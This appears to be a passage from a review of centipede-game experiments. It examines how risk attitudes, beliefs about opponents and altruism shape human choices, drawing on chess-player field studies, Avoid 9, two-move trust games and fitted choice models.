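There is little direct evidence from centipede games. In the most relevant study, *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues, 2026), 297 online participants made the first move in a 20-node game against a pre-programmed partner. Of these, 22 never continued, 63 always continued, and 212 continued sometimes.

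The researchers measured risk attitude in three ways. The first was a list of lotteries with stated odds. In the second, participants chose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier option and learned from experience what each paid. The third was the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump makes a balloon more valuable but may burst it, and the participant earns nothing for a burst balloon. The average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst measures risk-taking.

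Only the balloon task was related to behaviour in the centipede game. The more participants pumped, the more likely they were to always continue rather than never continue. Ten additional pumps were associated with an estimated 2.2 times the odds (95% interval about 1.5 to 3.3). Pumping did not predict how long the other 212 participants continued. The statistical model, which also included measures of patience and planning, explained only 7.5% of the variation in choices.

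These results are only indirect evidence about the first move, because the main comparison leaves out the 212 participants in between, who also continued at the first node. A direct test would compare the 22 who stopped at that node with the 275 who continued.

The balloon task may also measure more than risk attitude. People normally do it without knowing how likely the balloon is to burst, so an optimist will pump more and may also expect a partner to continue. Keupp and colleagues add that people may pump more because they want to earn as much as possible. The task also resembles a centipede game, since participants repeatedly decide whether to take what they have or go on, and someone who enjoys continuing would go further in both. Everyone did the balloon task immediately after the centipede game and knew what they had earned in that game, which could have affected how much they pumped.

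Choices in the three risk tasks did not correlate with one another. In the study's other two cooperation games, people who took more risks in the experience-based task cooperated less. The researchers would have found that risk-takers cooperate more in the centipede game if they had used only the balloon task, and no relationship if they had used only the lottery list.

*Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes two experiments with both a lottery list and a four-node centipede game. Participants in the second experiment made more risk-averse lottery choices than those in the first, yet first movers stopped at node 1 slightly less often (25% vs. 28%). Greater risk aversion should have made them stop more often, but comparing two groups is a weak test because the groups could also have differed in their beliefs about their opponents.

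Many centipede experiments measure something other than risk attitude. Saponara and colleagues tested cognitive reflection, the ability to override an intuitive wrong answer, and found that it did not predict choices. Le Coq and colleagues measured beliefs in a six-node game with 96 participants. Players were about 4 percentage points more likely to continue for each additional opponent, out of 12, whom they expected to continue at the next node. The difference between expecting none to continue and expecting all 12 to was about 49 points.

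The relationship is strong, but players stated their beliefs after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their moves. The study also did not measure risk attitude, so it cannot show whether the more pessimistic players were more risk-averse.

### How beliefs can hide or imitate risk aversion

Suppose half the first movers in McKelvey and Palfrey's game are risk neutral and half have logarithmic utility. Their thresholds are 14% and 33%, respectively. The table shows what an experimenter would observe if the two groups held different beliefs about the opponent's chance of continuing.

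| Belief of risk-neutral players | Belief of risk-averse players | First moves | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Everyone continues | Both groups are above their thresholds |
| 25% | 25% | Only risk-neutral players continue | Risk aversion |
| 40% | 10% | Only risk-neutral players continue | Pessimism: the risk-averse players would stop even if they were risk neutral |
| 20% | 40% | Everyone continues | Optimism offsets risk aversion |

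Risk aversion measured with a lottery list would predict the first move perfectly in the second and third rows, but it is the cause only in the second. The measure would predict nothing in the first and last rows, even though risk aversion would have made the cautious players in the last row stop if they had held the same 20% belief as the others.

The pattern in the third row would arise if cautious people expected opponents to be cautious too. Asking people about their beliefs helps, but if risk-averse people are more pessimistic and the experimenter measures their pessimism inaccurately, some of its effect will still look like an effect of risk aversion.

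A lottery list with the same payoffs as the game would avoid assuming a particular utility function. *Which Expectations to Follow* used such a list for the stag-hunt game, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. For the first move of Healy's low-risk game, the list could offer a sure $12 or a gamble on $17 or $11, with a different chance of winning $17 in each row. The chance at which someone switches to the gamble is their belief threshold, at least for a player who plans to stop at the next turn. Healy's utility ratings come close to measuring this threshold, but they combine risk attitude with concern for the other player. A list that paid only the participant would separate the two, and the experimenter could then compare each person's threshold with a belief measured before the first move.

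## Experiments that change who the opponent is

Another way to separate belief from risk attitude is to keep the payoffs fixed and change the opponent. A selfish player's belief threshold depends on the payoffs and the player's own utility function, so it stays the same when a student who has been playing other students faces a chess master. If the student then makes a different first move, it is either because they expect the master to behave differently or because they feel differently about the master, for example by caring less about what the master earns.

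Risk aversion can still determine who switches moves when the opponent changes. Suppose first movers in McKelvey and Palfrey's game think that students continue 60% of the time and chess masters 25%. A risk-neutral first mover needs a 14% chance that the opponent will continue, and so continues against both. A first mover with logarithmic utility needs a 33% chance, and so continues against the student but stops against the master. The change in belief causes the switch, but only in the more risk-averse player, so the number of people who switch does not measure how much beliefs changed.

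The method also requires the player to stay the same. Le Coq and colleagues cite an experiment by Bornstein and co-authors in which groups ended centipede games sooner than individuals did. But the groups played against other groups, so both the player and the opponent had changed.

### Chess players and students

In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play a six-node centipede game in which the first mover could take $4 and leave the opponent $1 by stopping immediately. The payoffs were ten times those in McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game, so the thresholds were the same for players with constant relative risk aversion. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's field experiment, 69% of first movers stopped immediately.

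Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) analyses the data from 211 games at tournaments in Spain. All 26 first movers with the title of Grandmaster, the highest in chess, stopped at the first node. So did 22 of the 29 International Masters and 11 of the 15 Federation Masters, the next two titles. The overall figure implies that a little over 60% of the other first movers stopped there. Only two of the Grandmasters' 26 opponents were also Grandmasters, so knowing that they faced another Grandmaster does not explain why all 26 stopped.

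Students rarely ended the game at the first node. Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013) reports that 3% of games between students ended there, and Causal Methods gives 7.5% for another set of student games. The 69% for chess players comes from tournaments, not from the laboratory experiment, in which people played ten times, although Futility Closet presents it as a result from the same laboratory tests as the 3%. Comparing pairs of students with pairs of chess players changes both the player and the opponent.

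The mixed pairings in the laboratory are more informative. Students stopped immediately about ten times as often against chess players as against other students, or roughly 30% of the time if the baseline was 3%. Chess players stopped less often against students than against each other. They presumably understood backward induction equally well in both cases, so they must have expected students to play differently or felt differently about them.

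Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that choices depend on a player's own rationality and assessment of the opponent's rationality, not on altruism. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, objects that people may have expected students to be more altruistic or cooperative than chess players. That expectation would give a selfish first mover the same reason to continue as doubts about the opponent's rationality. Students could also have learned to stop over the ten repetitions, after chess players had stopped on them a few times. An average over all ten games mixes what students expected at the start with what they learned.

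### The same game at American tournaments

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the field experiment with the same payoffs at two US tournaments and got almost the opposite result.

| | Spanish tournaments | American tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 211 | 102 |
| First movers who stopped immediately | 69% | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters who stopped immediately | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |

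The American players also played two games that test backward induction without depending on beliefs or generosity. In the easier one, two players took turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever reached exactly 100 won $10, and the other player got nothing. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In the harder version, players could add any number from 1 to 10, and the totals to aim for were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100.

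In the easier version, 57% of pairs were on the winning path by the time the total reached 10. In the harder version, only 13% of first players began with 1 and then kept to the winning path. Fifteen people played both versions perfectly, and ten of them moved first in the centipede game. None of the ten stopped immediately, nor did any of the 17 first movers with the next-best results. Four stops in 102 games are too few to tell whether skilled players stop more or less often than others. But if skill at backward induction normally led people to stop, as the Spanish results suggested, at least some of these 27 would have stopped.

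American first movers who continued earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. About 90% of second movers who got the chance continued too. Even a first mover with a relative risk aversion of 3, far more cautious than most people, would prefer to continue if the opponent was more than 76% likely to do the same.

In the Spanish games, by contrast, opponents stopped in eight of the 11 games in which an International Master or Federation Master continued at the first node, and continued in three. A first mover who planned to stop at node 3 would have earned $5.82 on average against these opponents, more than the $4 for stopping immediately. But a 27% chance of continuation is above the threshold for linear utility and below the one for logarithmic utility, so a player with logarithmic utility should have stopped. Eleven games are too few to establish the true rate, but they suggest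 that many of the Spanish players who stopped could have had accurate beliefs and a strong dislike of risk. These players could also have been risk neutral and too pessimistic about the chance that their opponents would continue.

Players in both countries may therefore have had roughly accurate expectations of the people around them. This would explain how two groups of chess players could behave so differently in the same game, but not why their expectations differed.

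Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating. Players sometimes agree on a draw before a late-round game when it suits both, or agree to split the prize money 60–40 to reduce uncertainty. But agreed draws are common throughout chess, so they do not easily explain why only the American players cooperated. The prize-splitting also suggests that some of these players dislike risk, so their willingness to continue looks more like confidence in the opponent than a taste for gambling.

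The designs also differed slightly. Levitt and colleagues kept opponents anonymous and in separate rooms, and did not tell participants that they were playing against other chess players, although most participants probably assumed they were. Each pair played the centipede game and both number games together. Playing a number game first does not seem to have made people more cooperative, because only 1.9% of first movers stopped immediately when the centipede game came first and participants did not yet know that more games would follow.

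One American Grandmaster said he would stop if the opponent were an enemy who would use the money to hurt him. He continued because "this man is my friend. I can trust him." These remarks involve both how he feels about the opponent having money and what he expects the opponent to do. Changing the opponent from a friend to an enemy would change both, so we could not tell which had caused a different move.

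In a review of centipede experiments, Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2016) concluded that concern for others, including for what is best for the pair, best explains cooperation. The American results fit this conclusion at the last node, where 37% of the players who reached it gave up $64 by continuing. But even a selfish player had ample reason to continue at the first node.

### Partners from the same group

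If people continue because they care about the other player, they should continue longer with someone they feel close to. Le Coq and colleagues tested this by dividing 96 students into groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Members of each group could chat among themselves while guessing who had painted two more pictures. Earlier experiments had found that people are more generous towards fellow members of groups formed this way.

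Half the participants then played a six-node centipede game with a member of their own group, and the other half with a member of the other group. The payoffs matched those in the chess experiments, but in points worth 5 cents each, so the first mover could take 20 cents by stopping immediately. Everyone chose in advance whether to stop at each of their nodes.

People continued for longer with members of the other group, although the difference in stopping points was only weakly significant (p = 0.087). The most common plan was never to stop with a partner from the other group, and to stop at the third opportunity with a partner from one's own. Pairs from different groups also earned more, averaging 58 points per person against 35 for pairs from the same group. Greater generosity towards fellow members would have produced the opposite pattern.

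First movers' reported beliefs also differed little between the groups. On average, they guessed that 1.3 out of 12 second movers from their own group would stop at node 2, compared with 1.5 from the other group. Both guesses imply a nearly 90% chance that the second mover would continue, so most first movers had good reason to continue with either partner. The effect of group membership came mainly from plans for later nodes.

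People's moves followed their stated beliefs more closely when their partner came from the same group. Players stated how many of 12 opponents they expected to continue at the next node. For each additional opponent, a player's own chance of continuing rose by 5.6 percentage points with a partner from the same group and by 2.8 points with a partner from the other group. Le Coq and colleagues suggest that people see members of their own group as similar to themselves and so feel able to predict what they will do.

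They modeled this with a player who acts on a weighted average of a stated belief and a starting assumption that the partner is equally likely to choose any plan. Under that assumption, the partner has a 75% chance of continuing at the first opportunity. The estimated weight on the assumption was about 2% for partners from the same group and 67% for partners from the other group.

For example, a first mover who says that the partner has a 10% chance of continuing would act as if the chance were 11% with a partner from the same group and 54% with a partner from the other group. An 11% chance is too low to justify continuing even for someone risk neutral, but 54% is high enough even with logarithmic utility. So uncertainty about the opponent can favour continuing, much as it does in Eichberger and colleagues' model when the threshold is low.

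Differences in risk attitude are an unlikely explanation, because participants were randomly assigned to one kind of partner or the other. When the model estimated risk aversion separately for the two groups of participants, the difference was zero, though the standard error of 0.4 leaves room for a substantial one. The interpretation of the stated beliefs is less secure, because participants reported them after choosing their moves, and the weights are model estimates, not participants' own reports of how much they trusted their predictions.

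### Giving up a sure win

Rampal designed a game in which first movers could not gain by cooperating but might take a risk because they thought the opponent was bad at backward induction. In Avoid 9, two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by removing enough items to bring each pair of moves to a total of four. The box then goes from nine to five to one, and the first mover has to take the last item.

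Before the game, both players state whether they want to go first or second, and the computer randomly carries out one player's choice. Winning after moving second pays 200 points ($3.33), while winning after moving first pays 500 ($8.33). The loser gets 50 points ($0.83). A player who knows how to win can secure 200 points by going second, or gamble by going first, which pays 500 if the opponent makes a mistake and 50 otherwise.

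This choice is of the same kind as stopping or continuing, with *S*, *L* and *H* equal to 200, 50 and 500. A risk-neutral player should go first if the chance of a mistake is above 33%, and a player with logarithmic utility should do so only if it is above 60%.

Rampal gave 74 people 12 rounds of practice against each other. The share who asked to go first fell from 78% in round one to 3% in round 12, which suggests that they had learned how to win and realized that their opponents had too. He then mixed them with 80 beginners for another eight rounds and told each player whether their opponent was experienced.

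Experienced players were significantly more likely to ask to go first when the opponent was a beginner. Generosity doesn't explain this, because they took every chance to win that a beginner's mistake gave them (15 out of 15). The payoffs and the participants were also the same for both kinds of opponent. The difference must therefore come from the belief that beginners would make more mistakes.

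In the first two mixed rounds, experienced players who went first against a beginner earned an average of 216 points, compared with 194 for those who went second. The first average implies that beginners made a losing mistake in about 37% of these games, so the gamble was barely worthwhile for a risk-neutral player. A player with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, which is typical on Holt and Laury's list, would need a mistake rate of 46% and should have taken the sure win. Those who gambled may have been less risk averse than most people, or they may have overestimated how often beginners go wrong. Changing the opponent shows that beliefs affected the choice, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

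The beginners did not adjust significantly to the opponent's experience. A player has to understand a game fairly well to know what kind of mistake an opponent might make, so we should not expect everyone to respond to a change of opponent.

In a second experiment, the players had to judge the opponent's ability for themselves. Each round began with everyone playing a 13-item version against a computer that never made a mistake. Experienced players then saw how their next human opponent had done against the computer, and were more likely to ask to go first if that opponent had lost. Players could not come out ahead by losing on purpose to look weak, because a loss to the computer left them 450 points worse off, more than they could gain afterwards from looking weak.

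Rampal argues that these results partly reconcile the two chess studies. They show that people exploit an opponent's weakness at backward induction, as Palacios-Huerta and Volij believed chess players had done with students. But players in a centipede game also have a reason to cooperate, so the same people might continue there for that reason.

### When doubt favours the safe move

Doubting that the opponent is rational is a reason to take the risk in a centipede game and in Avoid 9, but a reason to play safe in some two-move games. In these two-move games, the first mover can take a sure payoff or let the second mover choose between two outcomes, one of which is better for both players. A first mover who trusts the second mover to choose the better outcome should pass up the sure payoff.

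Rosenthal's question about a million dollars had this structure. *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment* (Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues, 2016) lists the results of experiments based on it, including one by Beard and Beil (1994) and another by Goeree and Holt (2001). The table shows some of these results. *S* is again the sure payoff, and *L* and *H* are the first mover's payoffs if the second mover chooses the worse or the better outcome.

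| Experiment | *S*, *L*, *H* | Second mover's loss from choosing badly | Threshold, linear / logarithmic | First movers who played safe | Second movers who chose well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and Beil | 9.75, 3, 10 | 0.25 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 66% | 83% |
| Beard and Beil | 9, 3, 10 | 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.91 | 65% | 100% |
| Beard and Beil | 7, 3, 10 | 0.25 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 20% | 100% |
| Beard and Beil | 9.75, 3, 10 | 2 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 47% | 100% |
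| Goeree and Holt | 80, 20, 90 | 60 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 16% | 100% |
| Goeree and Holt | 80, 20, 90 | 2 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 52% | 75% |
| Goeree and Holt | 400, 100, 450 | 2 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 80% | 80% |

The first three rows differ in the first mover's threshold. When the sure payoff fell from 9 to 7, far fewer first movers took it, so many must have thought the second mower was likely, but not almost certain, to choose well. Their caution was sometimes justified. In the first row, 83% of second movers chose well, and a first mover who relied on them would have earned 8.81 on average, less than the sure 9.75.

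Comparing the first and fourth rows gives clearer evidence about beliefs. The first mover's own payoffs are the same in both, but when a bad choice cost the second mover 2 instead of 0.25, the share of first movers who played safe fell from 66% to 47%. The effect was larger in Goeree and Holt's first two games, where cutting the second mover's loss from 60 to 2 raised the share playing safe from 16% to 52%. A selfish first mover's threshold does not change in either comparison, so first movers must have thought that people are less reliable when mistakes cost them little, as the second movers in Goeree and Holt's games in fact were.

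Goeree and Holt found that 84% of first movers relied on the second mover when a bad choice would have cost that person 60. Dunbar and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they cite Goeree and Holt as showing that players usually do not trust their rivals to be rational.

Goeree and Holt's last game multiplied the first mover's payoffs by five but kept the second mover's loss at 2. The proportion playing safe rose from 52% to 80%. Constant relative risk aversion predicts no change in the threshold. First movers may have become more risk averse at higher stakes, as Holt and Laury's participants did with lotteries, or they may have doubted that anyone would care about losing 2 out of 350. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed both the stakes and the relative size of the second mover's loss.

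A second mover may choose the lower payoff on purpose. In Goeree and Holt's second game, a second mover who takes 68 instead of 70 reduces the first mover's payoff from 90 to 20, and so finishes ahead instead of behind. First movers may have feared envy or spite as much as a mistake. The difference matters less for predicting the first move, since both fears lower the expected chance of a good choice, but it means that first movers who play safe do not always doubt the opponent's reasoning.

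Having the same people play both a centipede game and one of these two-move games could help separate risk attitude from belief. Someone who mainly dislikes risk should tend to play safe in both. Someone who doubts that others are rational should tend to continue in the centipede game and play safe in the two-move game. Someone who expects kindness from others should take the risk in both. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

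### Partners whose move is known

In the two-move game, experimenters can also remove all doubt about the opponent. *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty* (Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues, 2016) paired some participants with another person and others with a computer that always chose the better outcome. The instructions stated in bold type that the computer would do so "at each round, without exception". Both players chose at the same time, but the payoffs were those of the two-move game.

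A participant who understands and believes the instructions takes no risk by relying on the computer. In the version where the sure payoff is €9.75, relying on the computer pays €10 for certain, so neither risk aversion nor pessimism about the partner is a reason to take the €9.75. Participants who still take it either are not using the information about the partner or do not care about the extra 25 cents. The researchers can treat these choices as a baseline and attribute any additional safe choices with a human partner to uncertainty about that person.

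An earlier experiment by two of the researchers, Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn, shows why such a baseline is useful. In one game, participants could take a sure €8.50 or rely on a partner, which paid €10 if the partner chose well and €6.50 otherwise. Relying on the partner was the better choice if the probability of the partner choosing well was above 57% under linear utility, or 62% under logarithmic utility. About 94% of partners chose well, yet 26% of participants took the sure payoff. These participants may have been too pessimistic about their partners, or may have ignored the partner's side of the game.

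Hanaki and colleagues found that uncertainty about partners explained only part of participants' failure to rely on them. Participants also often took the sure payoff when playing with the computer. This is a serious problem for any attempt to infer risk aversion or beliefs from safe choices, because some people choose safely even when nothing is uncertain. The researchers cite eye-tracking evidence from similar games that some players never look at the other player's payoffs.

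Participants also took Raven's test, which measures abstract reasoning using visual patterns. Those with high scores responded more strongly to whether their partner was a person or the computer. In their study of fluid intelligence, using data from 200 people in Paris, Hanaki and colleagues report that participants with low scores did not react to the difference. Because these participants, like Rampal's beginners, did not adjust to the opponent, a comparison of averages would understate how much beliefs matter to people who do adjust.

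Human pairs reached the best outcome more often as they gained experience. With the sure payoff at €8.50, the share of pairs that did so rose from 33% in the first round to 70% in the tenth. With the sure payoff at €9.75, it rose from 20% to 53%. A one-shot comparison of opponents may therefore give a different result from one that averages over ten rounds. The same concern applies to the laboratory games between students and chess players.

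The computer in these experiments was a machine rather than a person, and participants also knew exactly what it would do. The Hedden and Zhang experiment that Ghosh and colleagues cite changed only whether the opponent was described as human or as a machine, and this made little difference to people's decisions. Participants could not tell from that description alone how the opponent would choose, but they could judge this from the chess players' reputation, the beginners' lack of practice or the instruction that the computer would never choose badly. Those who understood the game could then use that knowledge when deciding whether to take the risk.

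## Statistical models fitted to players' choices

In many centipede experiments, researchers recorded only the moves. To learn about risk attitudes and beliefs from these data, they specify a model of how people choose, calculate how often games would end at each node under that model, and look for the parameter values that bring these predictions closest to the results.

### From assumptions to stopping probabilities

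In the usual version of quantal response equilibrium, where players make errors and allow for those of others, a player stops with probability

*P*(stop) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*λ*)),

where *d* is the utility of stopping minus the expected utility of continuing, and *λ* is the amount of noise in the player's choices. If the two moves are equally good, the player stops half the time. As *λ* approaches zero, the player almost always picks the better move, and when *λ* is very large, the player might as well toss a coin. (Some papers use the inverse of *λ* and call it precision.)

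"Equilibrium" here means that players know how often others make mistakes at each node. The model sets each player's belief equal to the opponent's predicted behaviour, so the researcher does not estimate beliefs separately.

Georgalos fitted this model to McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game. For players with linear utility, he estimated *λ* at $2.13. The predictions start from the last node.

1. At node 6, Player 2 chooses between $12.80 and $6.40. The difference is three times the noise, so Player 2 stops with probability 0.95.
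2. At node 5, Player 1 can stop for $6.40. Continuing brings $3.20 with probability 0.95 and $25.60 with probability 0.05, an average of $4.26. Stopping is better by $2.14, about the same as the noise, so Player 1 stops with probability 0.73.
3. At node 4, Player 2 can stop for $3.20. Continuing brings $1.60 if Player 1 stops at node 5 and otherwise leads to node 6, for an average of $4.52. Continuing is now the better move, and Player 2 stops with probability 0.35.

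The table continues the calculation to the first node and adds the results from the 295 games that Georgalos analysed.

| Node | Payoff from stopping | Average payoff from continuing | Predicted to stop | Observed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $2.67 | 26% | 3% |
| 2 | $0.80 | $3.18 | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | $1.60 | $4.07 | 24% | 25% |
| 4 | $3.20 | $4.52 | 35% | 37% |
| 5 | $6.40 | $4.26 | 73% | 68% |
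| 6 | $12.80 | $6.40 | 95% | 70% |

The model fits choices well in the middle of the game and poorly at both ends. At the first node, continuing is worth $2.27 more than stopping, which is hardly more than the noise, so the model predicts that a quarter of first movers will stop by mistake, but almost none did. A smaller *λ* would not fix this, because the last movers would then make even fewer mistakes, giving everyone before them less reason to continue.

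### Overweighting unlikely continuations

One possible remedy is to let players treat unlikely events as more likely than they are. Psychologists and economists call this probability weighting, and a common formula for it is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*).

When *γ* is 1, the weight equals the probability. When *γ* is somewhat below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. At *γ* = 0.744, for example, a 5% chance gets a weight of 10%, and a 90% chance gets a weight of 81%.

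Blavatskyy (2015), in *Behavior in the centipede game*, applied this idea to a long game in which payoffs rise gradually to about 100. A player who continues loses 1 if the opponent stops next, and gains 1 if the opponent continues and the player then stops. If both players continued with probability 0.5 at every later node, the expected gain from continuing would be zero. The last mover prefers to stop and so continues less than half the time. Continuing at the previous node therefore lowers that player's expected payoff, so that player also continues less than half the time, and the same reasoning applies back to the first node. Random errors alone therefore cannot explain why most people continue early in this game.

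Blavatskyy compares continuing to the St Petersburg lottery, which offers ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities. A player who overweights the small chances of reaching the large payoffs may prefer to continue. With *γ* at 0.61, a typical value from gambling experiments, he finds that players almost always continue at first and become likely to stop only in the last 10 to 20 nodes. This explanation needs errors as well as overweighting, because without errors the last mover would certainly stop and there would be no small probability to overweight.

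The 50% limit depends on the payoffs, however. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, a risk-neutral player does better by continuing if the opponent has more than a one-in-seven chance of continuing, so errors alone can make continuing the more common move. Georgalos repeats the limit for the last four nodes, but it doesn't hold in the game he analyses, since his estimates without weighting imply that 65% of players continue at node 4.

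Probability weighting also changes the minimum belief a player needs to continue. At *γ* = 0.744, it lowers that minimum in McKelvey and Palfrey's game from 14% to 9% for a player with linear utility, and from 33% to 31% for one with logarithmic utility. In Healy's winner-take-all game, it raises the minimum under linear utility from 78% to 87%. Overweighting therefore makes continuing more attractive only when a small chance of success is enough to justify it.

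Researchers cannot tell from choices in one game whether a player overweights a 9% chance or believes that the chance is 14%. If their model assumes that players' beliefs are correct, they will attribute the choice to probability weighting in both cases.

### Five models and 295 games

Georgalos used six-move games from four studies, taking only the first round from McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. He compared three error models that differ in the players' attitude to risk, an error model in which players think the opponent may be an altruist, and a level-k model in which level 0 always continues.

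A model with more parameters usually fits better, so he used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the logarithm of the probability the model gives the data. Lower values are better. He also tested how well each model predicted new data by estimating it on four of his five datasets and predicting the fifth, leaving out each dataset in turn. In the last column, values closer to zero are better.

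| Model | AIC | Predicted to stop at node 1 | Total prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, linear utility | 1184.7 | 26% | −567.3 |
| Errors, weighting, linear utility | 1126.5 | 15% | −516.8 |
| Errors, weighting, curved utility | 1042.1 | 6% | −478.4 |
| Level-k with errors | 1045.1 | 3% | −488.4 |
| Errors and possible altruists | 1124.6 | 13% | −507.1 |

The model that combined probability weighting with curved utility ranked first on both measures, with an estimated risk aversion of 0.866 and a weighting parameter of 0.744. The level-k model ranked second and the altruist model third. Georgalos concluded that risk attitudes and probability weighting explain the data better than limited reasoning or altruism.

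The full model and level-k performed almost equally well. The full model fitted only slightly better in a direct test (p = 0.049), and level-k did slightly better on another common criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily (1052.4 against 1053.1). Level-k also predicted better in three of the five datasets, though the full model's advantage in the other two was larger. On two small sets of four-move games, each model did better on one. Kawagoe and Takizawa had earlier found, using some of the same data, that level-k predicted first-round play better than an error model, even one that included altruists.

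The data also contain very little information about why people stop at the first node, because only ten of the 295 games ended there. Georgalos left out the Spanish chess players, most of whom stopped immediately. Including their 211 games would have raised the share of games ending at the first node from 3% to about 31%, and one set of parameters would probably not describe both groups well.

### Why risk-averse players still continue

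A risk aversion of 0.866 is fairly high. It corresponds to seven safe choices on Holt and Laury's list, while about half of Teyssier's students made five or six. Yet the model correctly predicts that almost all first movers will continue, because it also predicts that their opponents will continue.

If players weight probabilities accurately and plan to stop at their next turn, a risk aversion of 0.866 gives a belief threshold of 0.30 at every node before the last. The model's predictions are worked out backward from the end of the game.

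1. At node 6, Player 2 continues by mistake 13% of the time.
2. At node 5, Player 1 gives this chance a weight of 19%. That is below 30%, so stopping is better, but the difference in utility is small and Player 1 continues 34% of the time.
3. At node 4, that 34% chance makes the two moves nearly equally attractive, and Player 2 continues 56% of the time.
4. At nodes 3, 2 and 1, the chances of continuing are 74%, 86% and 94%.

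A first mover who faces an 86% chance that the opponent will continue would need a risk aversion of at least 3 to prefer stopping, even if they underweight that chance. Almost everyone tested with the usual lottery lists is less risk-averse than that, so the estimate of 0.866 comes mainly from behaviour later in the game.

### Risk aversion or larger errors at higher stakes

Curved utility also changes the errors the model predicts, apart from any effect of risk. The chance of an error depends on how much utility the player would lose, and curvature makes large sums count for less. Halving $12.80 at the last node loses 32 times as much utility as halving 40 cents at the first if utility is linear, but only 1.6 times as much at the estimated risk aversion. The curved model therefore allows people to choose carefully between small sums and carelessly between large ones, relative to the amounts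 at stake. Its better fit could come from this change in errors even if the players were indifferent to risk.

We can check this with the same 295 games by keeping players risk neutral and letting the noise grow with the payoffs. If the noise at each node is a fixed multiple of what the player gets by stopping, it doubles from node to node. Fitting this model to the pooled results gives an AIC of about 1,074, compared with 1184.7 when the noise is constant. A model with logarithmic utility and constant noise gives about 1,079. Neither includes probability weighting, and each has only one parameter. (Georgalos estimated neither of them.)

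Larger errors at higher stakes can therefore account for most of the improvement in fit that seems to show risk aversion. But the simple risk-neutral model predicts that only 40% of players will stop at node 5, when 68% did. The simple logarithmic model predicts about 64% there, but it also predicts that 10% of first movers will stop immediately, when only 3% did. Risk aversion may still partly explain late stops.

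Node 5 is the best place to look for an effect of risk aversion. Of the 37 players who reached node 6, 11 (30%) continued. That is well above the 14% chance of the opponent continuing that a risk-neutral player needs to continue at node 5, but slightly below the 33% that a player with logarithmic utility needs. The many players who stopped at node 5 could have been risk averse with accurate beliefs, or risk neutral and too pessimistic. Georgalos's model assumes accurate beliefs, so under it their caution must come from utility, weighting or error.

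The way he combined the studies has a similar problem. He used the 1992 payoffs for all the games, although the American chess players could win ten times as much. This assumes that an experiment with ten times the payoffs has ten times the noise in dollars. But the linear models hold the noise constant within each game, even though the payoffs double five times.

Georgalos generated artificial data from each of his five models to test whether his method could tell them apart. Selecting by AIC identified the right model every time, so the method appears able to distinguish among these five. But the test cannot rule out a model he did not include, such as one with noise that grows with the stakes.

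### Sixteen games to separate the theories

Researchers can use more varied payoffs to distinguish between explanations that make similar predictions in the standard centipede game. In *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016) had 151 people in Bilbao each play 16 six-node games in a fixed role. Participants chose in advance where to stop and learned nothing about others' choices until the end, so they could not adjust to them.

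The total payoff grew in eight of the games, stayed constant in two, shrank in two, and went both up and down in four. Level-k and quantal response equilibrium often make similar predictions in the standard game, but with these payoffs their predictions differed in more than half of the decisions.

In the standard growing-total game, only 4% of first movers planned to stop immediately, compared with 64% in one of the games with a shrinking total. But in three of the eight growing-total games, more than half of first movers also planned to stop immediately. In these three games, one player's payoffs rose slowly by design, which gave that player less reason to continue.

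The researchers used a mixture model to explain the choices. It assumes that each person follows one rule throughout, with some errors, and estimates the share of people who follow each rule. The researchers then dropped rules that described almost nobody or had very high error rates. The table shows the shares for the remaining rules under two assumptions about errors.

| Rule | Errors equally likely in any direction | Costly errors less likely |
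|---|---|---|
| Level-k, levels 1 to 3 | 63% | 57% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 27% | 29% |
| Stop at every opportunity | 8% | 11% |
| Aim for the highest possible payoff | 3% | 3% |

People who maximised the pair's total payoff made up only 1% or 2% of the population, and the selection procedure excluded this type. Iriberri and colleagues concluded that social preferences play a negligible role, and that most people either reason a limited number of steps or make errors and expect others to do the same.

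Level-k accounts for a large share of players, but these players often departed from the rule. Under the first assumption about errors, a level-1 player chose at random in 60% of decisions. Since one random choice in four matches the rule by luck, such a player's choices matched it only 55% of the time. The rule still predicts choices far better than guessing among four plans, but it leaves much of these players' behaviour unexplained.

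None of the rules allowed for risk aversion, because the researchers set utility equal to money. A cautious player might therefore have been classified with whichever group stopped at similar nodes. The study is better evidence about beliefs and altruism than about attitudes to risk.

### Why this differs from direct measures of altruism

Healy asked people how much they valued each outcome and found many altruists in a game where giving cost little. Iriberri and colleagues suggest that games in which the total payoff grows exaggerate how much altruism matters. Healy's results partly support this, since the share of altruistic preferences fell from about 44% to 9% when giving cost more. Altruism should look less important in an average over 16 games, including several where kindness was costly or pointless, than in the single game that most favors it.

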